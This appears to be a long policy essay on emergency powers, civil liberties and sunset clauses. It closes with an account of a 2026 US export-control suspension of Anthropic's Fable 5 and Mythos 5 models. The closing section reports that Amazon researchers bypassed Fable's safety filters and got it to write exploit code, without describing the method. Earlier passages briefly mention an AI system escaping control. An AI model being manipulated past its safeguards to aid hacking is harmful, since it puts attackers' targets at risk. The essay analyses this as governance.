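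A threat to billions of people makes the argument for torture more compelling, but in many technological emergencies torture would not be useful. A captured scientist cannot recall a virus that is already spreading, and perhaps no prisoner would know how to stop an AI system that has escaped control. The same kind of argument could still be used against lesser safeguards. An essay in the Winter 2025 edition of New Humanist warns that in a panic, AI experts might dismiss judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries, "insisting that extinction has no appeals process".

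### The liberties most at risk

Measures against dangerous technologies are more likely to affect liberties that governments may limit.

| Liberty | Possible emergency measure | A question that matters in judging it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication, including computer code | Ban on publishing a method or program | Is the information already public? |
| Freedom of research | Halt to one type of experiment | Could a safer experiment answer the same question? |
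| Private communication | Reading people's conversations with AI models | Do officials need grounds to suspect each person? |
| Property | Seizing chips or destroying samples | Does the owner receive compensation? |
| Access to a tool | Suspending an AI model | Do users have a substitute? |

People tell AI models about their health, work and marriages, so reading everyone's conversations with them would be much like opening everyone's letters. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept messages in bulk, but found that Britain's system broke the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because no independent body had to authorise the interception.

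Property usually has weaker protection in an emergency. In the 1920s, Virginia made landowners cut down red cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple orchards, and the US Supreme Court upheld the law although the state did not compensate them for the trees' value. Compensation would partly answer Waldron's objection, because it moves some of the burden from a few people to all taxpayers. Sagar describes a proposal by the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman to compensate innocent people caught up in emergency measures. The case for compensating an AI company is weaker if the company ignored warnings about its model, because taxpayers would then be covering losses caused by its carelessness.

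For most users, losing access to an AI model would be trivial compared with detention, as long as they could switch to another. But losing it for a month could be serious for a blind person who relies on it to describe their surroundings, or for a clinic that has built its records around it. A government could reduce the harm by exempting such uses, if the exemption did not recreate the danger.

### Licensing and secrecy under the US Constitution

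American courts do not use the four-step test, but they ask some similar questions. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the courts might treat a licence that developers would need before training or releasing a powerful model, and a secrecy system for dangerous AI research like the one that covers nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher have doubts about whether research secrecy would be legal, and these are more telling because they think both policies are sound.

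In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated source code, which people write and read, as protected speech, but did not extend this protection to the version that only a machine reads. The rulings do not bind other courts. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, but not the model's weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express ideas to another person. They also expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, partly because Americans have a right to receive information. Suspending a model could therefore limit its users' rights even if the model has none.

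A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court ruled on it.

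Mark and Scher doubt that secrecy for AI research would meet this standard, because the government had proof of what a nuclear bomb could do but no comparable proof for AI. The government can now cite a real incident, the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, though it injured nobody.

Licensing is more likely to survive a court challenge. Courts accept a licensing system that affects speech if its criteria are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify any refusal. A suspension order with no stated criteria, deadline or appeal would lack the safeguards that make licensing defensible.

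The legal standard also depends on whether the safety tests target particular content. A rule that applies regardless of a model's output needs only a substantial connection to an important public interest, while a rule against particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Few laws meet the stricter standard, but in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think a court would find the biological threat similar enough to the threat in that case, but might consider loss of control too abstract.

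The larger obstacle to licensing is administrative. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before they regulate matters of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher find no existing law that gives that permission for AI models. If Congress passed one, an agency would normally need up to 90 days for White House review of a draft rule, 30 to 180 days for public comment, and up to 90 more for a final review. If both reviews took the full time, the process would take seven months to a year, not counting the drafting. Congress can waive the comment period. Agencies can also skip it in an emergency, but a court may later decide that the emergency did not justify skipping it.

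### A few firms or everyone

A government can often pursue the same goal either by regulating a few companies or by watching the public.

| Goal | Measure aimed at a few firms | Measure aimed at everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a dangerous model out of use | Suspend it on the company's servers | Search personal computers for copies |
| Stop someone from making a virus | Make DNA suppliers screen orders | Monitor everyone who could place an order |
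| Limit large training runs | Inspect big data centres | Track all powerful computers |

Waldron's distinction is a weak argument for watching everyone rather than only large AI companies. If everyone is watched, the people who lose liberty also gain the protection, but a large AI company is not a vulnerable minority that needs this safeguard. It chose to build the product, profits from it and can afford good lawyers, and it loses mostly money.

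Universal surveillance also rarely burdens everyone equally, because officials decide whom to investigate. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic spying that led to charges against university scientists. It ended the campaign in 2022, after critics complained of bias against researchers of Chinese origin and several prosecutions collapsed. A system that monitored biologists could easily burden some researchers more than others too.

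An order addressed to a company can still be a measure against the public if it takes the public's records. The secret orders under section 215 went to a handful of phone companies but took the records of most of the country. An order requiring an AI company to hand over all its users' conversations would also be a measure against the public. Screening DNA orders stays close to a firm-level measure only if suppliers report the suspicious orders and don't share the rest.

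The two kinds can also become harder to tell apart as a system grows. Researchers who proposed in 2024 that governments monitor the computing power used to train advanced AI warned that such controls could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". According to New Humanist, the investor Peter Thiel called the idea a blueprint for totalitarianism that could end with officials watching every keystroke. Thiel has money in AI companies, and inspecting large data centres is a long way from monitoring individual users. A law could guard against such expansion by setting a minimum size of computer that inspectors may examine and requiring a new vote to lower it.

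Once a dangerous model has spread beyond its developer, searching every private computer might fail the test of suitability, even if it seems to be the only option left. A search that missed a single copy could leave the danger in place.

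## Who declares an emergency and what makes it end

Before officials could search private computers for copies of a dangerous model, someone would have to declare an emergency, and someone would later have to end it. In the United States the president can do both. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In 2017 the head of state could declare an emergency under 81% of those constitutions, up from 59% in 1950. Just over half required another body, usually the legislature, to approve the declaration. Only 36% both set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions.

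### Rome: the declarer does not get the powers

In a crisis, the Senate of the Roman Republic advised the consuls, the two elected heads of state, to appoint a dictator. By custom, the consul who made the appointment chose someone other than himself. The dictator commanded the army and could overrule other officials for up to six months. Roman historians wrote that Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and went back to his farm after about two weeks. Over three centuries, the Romans appointed dictators dozens of times, often just to hold an election or a religious ceremony. Historians know of no dictator in that period who kept the office by force.

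A consul who called for a dictator gave up power, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger. But only custom and the dictator's own restraint enforced the time limit. Sulla took Rome with his army and had himself made dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

A modern law could keep the power to declare an emergency separate from the power to act on it, without appointing a dictator. For example, an independent panel might declare an emergency over a pathogen or an AI model, while ministers used the emergency powers. The panel would gain no power from a false alarm, but it might still raise one to avoid blame for missing a real threat.

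### Schmitt: no rule can control the decision

The German jurist Carl Schmitt doubted that legal limits on declaring an emergency could hold. In *Political Theology* (1922), he defined the sovereign as "he who decides on the exception". Legislators cannot list every possible emergency in advance, or what each will require, so someone must decide on the spot that normal law no longer fits. Schmitt thought law could not control this decision, because the decision settles whether the law applies. In his view, whoever can make it holds the real power, whatever the constitution provides.

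Events in Germany seemed to support this. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures, which parliament could cancel. When parliament cancelled a decree in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version. A decree issued in February 1933, after a fire at the parliament building, suspended basic rights and stayed in force until 1945. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in the spring of 1933.

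A constitution can settle who declares an emergency, for how long, and who may overrule them, even though Schmitt was right that no list of emergencies can be complete. Weimar's drafters let the president dismiss the body meant to check him. Drafters can forbid this, and Bjørnskov and Voigt report that 15% of emergency provisions did by 2017. None adopted before 1950 did. A ruler with a loyal army could still ignore such a ban, but everyone would recognise doing so as a coup.

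### Ackerman: rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that an emergency should become harder to renew the longer it lasts. He designed this rule for terrorist attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001.

| Period | Votes needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week or two | None, because the executive acts alone |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
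| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Under Ackerman's proposal, just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency after about seven months. He would also give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee it. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of his voting rule. A state of emergency there lasts up to 21 days, a simple majority can extend it for up to three months, and each later extension needs a 60% majority.

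A supermajority requirement restrains a government only if there is an opposition. In July 2016, days after the attack in Nice, the National Assembly extended France's state of emergency by 489 votes to 26, far above the highest threshold Ackerman proposes. In December it approved another extension by 288 to 32. The 288 votes in favor were 90% of those cast but came from only half of the Assembly's 577 members, so whether they met the threshold would depend on how the rule counted absences.

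A government can also avoid the rule by using ordinary law. France moved its main emergency powers into ordinary law, which needs only a simple majority to pass. When COVID-19 arrived, South Africa declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency. A minister could extend the state of disaster month by month without a vote in parliament, and it lasted just over two years.

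If a danger lasts for years, Ackerman's scheme would let a small minority end powers that were still needed. Defenders can answer that legislators should deal with a lasting danger through permanent law, after a proper debate. But it would then be easier to pass a power permanently than to keep it temporarily, so a scheme meant to protect liberty would give legislators a reason to make emergency powers permanent.

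### Breaking the law openly, or never leaving it

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross argues for leaving the law as it is during an emergency. Officials who think they must act illegally to prevent a catastrophe should do so, admit it openly, and let the public judge them. A legislature might pass a law protecting them, or a jury might acquit them. They might also go to prison, and that risk should make them think hard beforehand. President Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority and then asked Congress to approve, which it did that August.

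An illegal act gives the next official no new power, because the law stays the same. But the model depends on officials admitting that they broke the law, and they usually prefer secrecy and a favourable legal opinion. The public learned about the bulk collection of phone records through a leak, nearly twelve years after it began. A frightened public may also forgive too much. Most Americans probably would have ratified the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942.

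The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus rejects both special emergency regimes and lawbreaking by officials. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), he argues that officials should always act under public rules, give reasons and face an independent hearing. Governments can adapt the hearing to a crisis, for instance by using lawyers with security clearance, but they should not abolish it. He calls a place without legal control a "black hole", and one where prisoners get a hearing but no real chance to contest the case a "grey hole". He considers grey holes worse because they make abuse look lawful.

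Tribe and Gudridge took a similar view in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a reply to Ackerman. They objected to having separate rules for normal periods and emergencies, because ordinary constitutional argument is most needed in a crisis. Real emergencies also seldom have a clear beginning or end. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman restated the fear behind his proposal, a "permanent and broad-scale destruction of fundamental rights". In his view, a society that refuses to create a limited emergency regime will end up with an unlimited one after the second or third attack.

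Adrian Vermeule argues against Dyzenhaus that grey holes are unavoidable. American law is full of vague standards, such as the requirement that an agency act reasonably, and judges relax these standards when they are afraid of getting in the government's way. If he is right, insisting on ordinary legality will protect people less than it seems to.

### How American courts have reviewed emergencies

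| Case | From the measure to the ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Korematsu* (1944) | 2 years and 7 months | Court upheld the measure |
| *Youngstown* (1952) | 8 weeks | President had to return the steel mills |
| *Boumediene* (2008) | More than 6 years | Prisoners could challenge their detention |
| *Learning Resources* (2026) | About a year | Tariffs had no legal basis |

In *Korematsu v. United States*, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold an order that excluded people of Japanese descent from much of the West Coast. The majority accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly tell loyal people from disloyal ones. Justice Jackson, dissenting, warned that the principle behind the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official who could plausibly claim an urgent need. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction after researchers discovered that the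 government had withheld evidence contradicting the army's claims. The Supreme Court disowned the decision in 2018.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued at once and won in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Congress had not given the president this power, and had rejected a proposal to do so a few years earlier. Lawyers still rely on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which holds that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when Congress is opposed. Jackson also suspected that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". After Truman gave the mills back, the workers went on strike for 53 days, but this did not stop the war effort.

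The *Boumediene* ruling came much too late for many of the men at Guantánamo Bay. A federal judge did not examine the case against Lakhdar Boumediene until November 2008, after the military had held him for almost seven years. The judge found the evidence too weak and ordered his release.

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits and used them to tax imports from nearly every trading partner. He also imposed tariffs on Brazil and India under other declarations (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorise tariffs (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs*, 2026). The Act lets a president "regulate" imports, but the Court treated taxation as a separate power that belongs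 to Congress (Paul Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*). The majority included two Trump appointees, Gorsuch and Barrett (TechNews, *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs*).

The government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs. Within hours of the ruling, it imposed replacements under another statute, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The emergencies also remained in effect after the ruling, and in March Trump renewed the one over trade deficits.

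Both presidents who lost quickly lost on whether Congress had authorised the measure, a kind of question judges routinely decide. The justices did not have to decide whether a strike would lose the war or whether a trade deficit is an emergency. In *Korematsu* they had to assess a claim about danger, and they believed the army. Lord Bingham likewise accepted that Britain faced an emergency before ruling against the Belmarsh detentions. Courts are therefore better at checking what a government does in an emergency than whether there is one. The winners in 1952 and 2026 also had the advantage of being businesses with lawyers, while prisoners had to wait longer for a ruling in their favour.

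### Do emergency powers ratchet upwards?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in every crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not all the way back to where it would otherwise have been. The next crisis then starts from a higher level, a pattern Higgs called a ratchet. New agencies defend their budgets, courts have already approved the new powers, and the public has got used to them. Governments also put old powers to new uses. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) grew out of the same law.

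Data on public spending only partly support Higgs. American federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. Spending also rose in many rich countries during long periods of peace, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth came from crises.

Posner and Vermeule, who defend trading liberty for security, think the ratchet is especially implausible for civil liberties. If each emergency had permanently reduced liberty, Americans would have less of it now than in 1798, when Congress made it a crime to publish malicious criticism of the president. In *Perilous Times* (2004), the legal scholar Geoffrey Stone found that Americans usually came to regret their wartime excesses. After 2001, for instance, the government did not intern Muslim citizens en masse. But people can gain free speech and lose privacy at the same time, so a general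 rise in liberty does not show that any particular power has ended.

Countries rarely remove emergency provisions from their constitutions for good. Bjørnskov and Voigt count only seventeen that have ever dropped them, and all except Austria later adopted new ones. The provisions have also become broader, naming about one type of crisis on average in 1950 and about 1.7 by 2011. The share that mention disasters rose from 7% in 1950 to 38% in 2017.

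In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt examined how fast civil liberties and the quality of institutions recovered after 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly, while others took a long time or may never have recovered. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power, which suggests that how long the damage lasts depends partly on constitutional rules.

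### American emergencies that outlive their causes

In June 2026 the United States had at least 44 national emergencies that the president had renewed within the past year, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Half of them dated from 2014 or earlier, and ten from 2001 or earlier. The oldest, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was 46 years old. The number in effect has grown since January 2019, when it was 31 (Fortune, 2019).

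A president can renew an emergency each year with one short notice. In March 2026 the White House (2026) renewed a second emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, saying that Iran's conduct continued to pose an "unusual and extraordinary threat", though it is hard to see what was unusual about it after 31 years. The law professor Somin (2026) complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have tried to turn such powers into "blank checks".

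These emergencies affect most Americans less than their number suggests, because most of them freeze the property of foreign officials, drug traffickers or armed groups. Some also end. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, President George W. Bush suspended wage rules for federal construction in the affected area and restored them eight weeks later. Presidents ended the emergencies over Côte d'Ivoire in 2016, Burundi in 2021 and Zimbabwe in 2024. The emergency over the 2009 influenza pandemic seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it.

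Congress has much less control. In April 2023 it ended the COVID-19 emergency by joint resolution, which President Biden signed. It had never ended a national emergency that way. When it voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

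*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so if 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a year without an emergency, 7 in 100 would erode in a year with one. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), also found an increase but put it at 59%, so its size is uncertain.

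The emergency might cause the decline in democracy by letting leaders get around legislatures and courts. But the crisis behind it, such as a coup attempt, could damage democracy whether or not the government declared an emergency. A leader who already meant to dismantle democracy might also declare an emergency to do so. Lührmann and Rooney compared emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make the patient worse.

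In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date, and his government held emergency powers for most of the next five years. Those powers gave Orbán more freedom to act, but they cannot explain the democratic decline that began a decade earlier. The Israel Democracy Institute, which compared five formerly stable democracies, dates Hungary's rapid decline from 2010.

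*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, considers how a terrorist attack might lead to democratic decline through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, or populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter more than emergency powers. If so, democracy could decline after an attack even in a country with excellent emergency rules.

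Natural disasters offer a better test of cause, because no government chooses when an earthquake happens. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that human rights suffered more after disasters in countries where an emergency was easier to declare. They also found more deaths where the constitution gave the executive more powers, even after allowing for the type of disaster and the number of people affected. They think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries with weak institutions may both write stronger emergency powers and have worse hospitals, and statistical controls may not fully account for this.

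The same two economists found that countries under a state of emergency after a terrorist attack were more likely to suffer further attacks. This is weaker evidence that emergencies backfire, because governments have the most reason to declare one when they expect more violence.

Governments also break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common in autocracies, and more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Among emergencies over domestic events, they were also more likely where the constitution listed more grounds for declaring an emergency.

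### COVID-19

The pandemic reached nearly every country within a few months, which made governments' choices unusually easy to compare. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments had declared a state of emergency. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt found in *This time is different?* (2021) that the pattern of declarations fitted governments' political incentives, as in earlier crises, and that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that parliament therefore could not meet, so parliament did not give the emergency the confirmation that the constitution required.

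Other governments avoided declaring an emergency at all. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees, and India imposed a severe national lockdown by executive order without involving parliament. People in both countries had bad memories of earlier states of emergency. Like South Africa, these governments used other powers instead, so strict rules for declaring an emergency may push governments towards powers with looser rules.

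Researchers at V-Dem, an institute in Sweden that measures democracy, listed nine kinds of violation of democratic standards during the pandemic. One was expanding executive power without a sunset clause and oversight. In a later study of 144 countries, they found no evidence that governments that broke the standards had lower death rates. Poor reporting probably does not explain this finding, because repressive governments may have hidden deaths, which would make their death rates look lower than they were.

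In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report that unlawful emergencies during the pandemic were substantially more likely among democracies, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Unlawful behaviour was also more likely in countries with a stronger rule of law. One possible explanation is that these countries have more detailed rules and judges who will rule that the government has broken them. In August 2020 New Zealand's High Court ruled that the government had lacked legal authority to make people stay at home during the first nine days of lockdown, though it accepted that the restriction was justified. A count of unlawful emergencies may not distinguish a mistake like that from a power grab.

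Courts had little experience to guide them and reacted "incoherently and ineffectively", according to the legal scholars Abiri and Guidi in *The Pandemic Constitution*. In May 2020 the US Supreme Court let California limit attendance at churches. In November, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, it blocked similar limits in New York. Spain's constitutional court ruled by six to five in July 2021 that the government had used the wrong kind of emergency for its first lockdown, more than a year after that emergency had ended.

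Most governments eventually lifted their COVID-19 restrictions, and the main temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in March 2022. But Liberties, a network of European civil-liberties groups, reported in 2022 that many of its members' governments had kept emergency powers after the crisis had passed.

### Time limits, renewal votes and independent reviewers

A sunset clause makes a power expire if legislators do nothing, when it would otherwise continue. These clauses have had mixed results.

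| Power | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US Sedition Act, 1798 | March 1801 | Expired |
| Israel's state of emergency, 1948 | Now one year at a time | Still in force after more than 75 years |
| British Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Six months at first | Parliament renewed or re-enacted it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001 |
| Canadian preventive arrests, 2001 | Five years | Lapsed in 2007; Parliament restored them in 2013 |
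| Canadian emergency over truckers' blockades, 2022 | 30 days | Government ended it after nine days |

Powers have tended to lapse when the people who had to renew them distrusted the people using them. In 1801 the House of Representatives narrowly refused to extend the Sedition Act, which the government had used against opposition newspapers. Powers lapsed in Canada in 2007, when the opposition parties outnumbered the government. Two PATRIOT Act powers lapsed in 2020, when different parties controlled the House and the Senate, and similar distrust helped end Section 702 in 2026.

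Where that distrust is missing, renewal becomes routine. Britain's Coronavirus Act required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. In September 2020, members had 90 minutes for debate and could only keep or reject all the powers together. They kept them by 330 votes to 24. Separate votes on each power would have given members a realistic way to drop the ones that were not working. Ministers made the lockdown rules under a separate 1984 law, which let them impose rules first and ask Parliament afterwards. The Commons did not debate the first lockdown rules until nearly six weeks after they took effect.

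A time limit may also help a government pass harsher powers than legislators would otherwise accept, because legislators expect a chance to reconsider them. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 went through Parliament in about two days, after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people. A sunset clause needs to cover actions already under way, or they may continue after it takes effect, as surveillance under Section 702 has.

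Several American reformers want emergencies to end unless Congress approves them. The Cato Institute proposes that Congress reapprove continuing IEEPA programmes every year. A simple majority in either chamber could then end a programme even if the president objected. But Congress would have more than forty emergencies to consider, and might well approve them in batches with little debate. Reformers could reduce that risk by requiring the president to show what each emergency had achieved.

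Independent reviewers are better placed than legislators to assess whether a power works, since they can read secret files and have more time. The evidence about their record comes mostly from individual cases. Bjørnskov and Voigt know of no dataset showing how judicial and legislative monitoring of emergencies has changed over time. Lord Carlile, an independent reviewer of terrorism law in Britain, repeatedly criticised a power that let police stop and search people without suspicion. Police used it about 100,000 times in 2009–10 and made no arrests for terrorism. The government stopped using it in 2010, but only after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against it, drawing on Carlile's reports.

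Canada requires a public inquiry after every national emergency. The inquiry into the 2022 blockades questioned the prime minister under oath. In 2023 its commissioner found, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal standard for declaring an emergency, but a federal judge disagreed in 2024. Canadians got the evidence and two reasoned opinions, but long after the emergency was over.

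New Zealand had quicker scrutiny. While its parliament was not sitting in the northern spring of 2020, a committee chaired by the opposition leader and with an opposition majority questioned ministers in public for about two months. This was close to what Ackerman had proposed, and it did not stop the government from acting quickly.

Reviewers can do little if the government they are reviewing controls their appointments. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the phone-records programme, leaving the board with too few members to open new investigations.

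## How existing powers were used against AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the US government for the first time made a company withdraw frontier AI models from the market. The Commerce Department relied on export controls, the rules on what goods and know-how American firms may send abroad. The government did not declare an emergency, and no judge or independent panel approved the step.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

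On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of vetted organisations to defend their own systems. Claude Fable 5 was for the public. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that Fable's filters passed requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

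Anthropic's relations with Washington were already poor. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a press report that one of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

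On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The next afternoon officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had withdrawn both models for all users.

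The order applied only to foreigners, so Americans could legally have kept using the models. But export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Its own foreign employees also lost access.

The models came back in stages. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful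 new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official testing.

### The evidence

The government said it acted because someone had demonstrated a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It did not publish the letter, which became public only when Bloomberg obtained it. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Perez noted that, as of October, the government had still disclosed no specific finding.

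Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no AI company can make a model that nobody can trick, so applying the same standard to every company would stop all new releases. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said instead that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and had acted only when the company refused.

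When Anthropic later tested the claim about other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. These are a company's tests of its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

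If that is right, the suspension did little good even if the bypass was real, because attackers could have done the same things with other tools.

The US and British governments, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to find a technique that would unlock a wide range of the hacking skills behind Fable's filters, and nobody had found one. Those skills are exceptional, and Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually succeed, so a defender of the order could still argue that the bypass was a warning. A second check of the Amazon report against other models would have been valuable, and the government could have ordered one, but it sent the letter little more than a day after the first phone call.

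### A power without a standard

Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the authority it used. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department adviser, thought it plausible. The department can send a company what is called an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things that the June letter might have controlled:

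- The model's weights are the clearest case of technology under export law. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- Some of the model's answers might count, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks.
- Any use of the model at all is the hardest to fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that.

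Commerce seems to have adopted the third reading, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a considerable stretch. The rules forbid the "release" of technology to foreigners, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Someone who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce could answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt finished programs anyway.

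Lutnick also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China. But the order covered citizens of every foreign country, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use.

Rozenshtein's main criticism, which would apply even if the order was lawful, is that it was a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Anthropic and its competitors could not learn from it how serious a bypass must be before the government steps in. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That is a kind of trigger, but officials announced it after using it and did not define the level.

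Without a standard, it is hard to tell whether the government restricted a model for security reasons or out of a grudge. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the administration, which had opposed AI licences for years, had created "the worst version" of a licensing system.

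Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a scale that rates bypasses by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find them. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is accurate, the technique would score low on at least the first measure. Officials could use such a scale to decide when to use the power, although companies would be writing the rules for their own products.

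### Proportionality, review and ending

Targeting foreigners repeated the mistake that Lord Bingham found in the Belmarsh detentions, since an American criminal could misuse Fable as easily as a foreign one. The order also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. It covered everyone who might do harm only because users' nationality was hard to check, and it therefore also covered hundreds of millions of harmless people. The reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to defend their systems.

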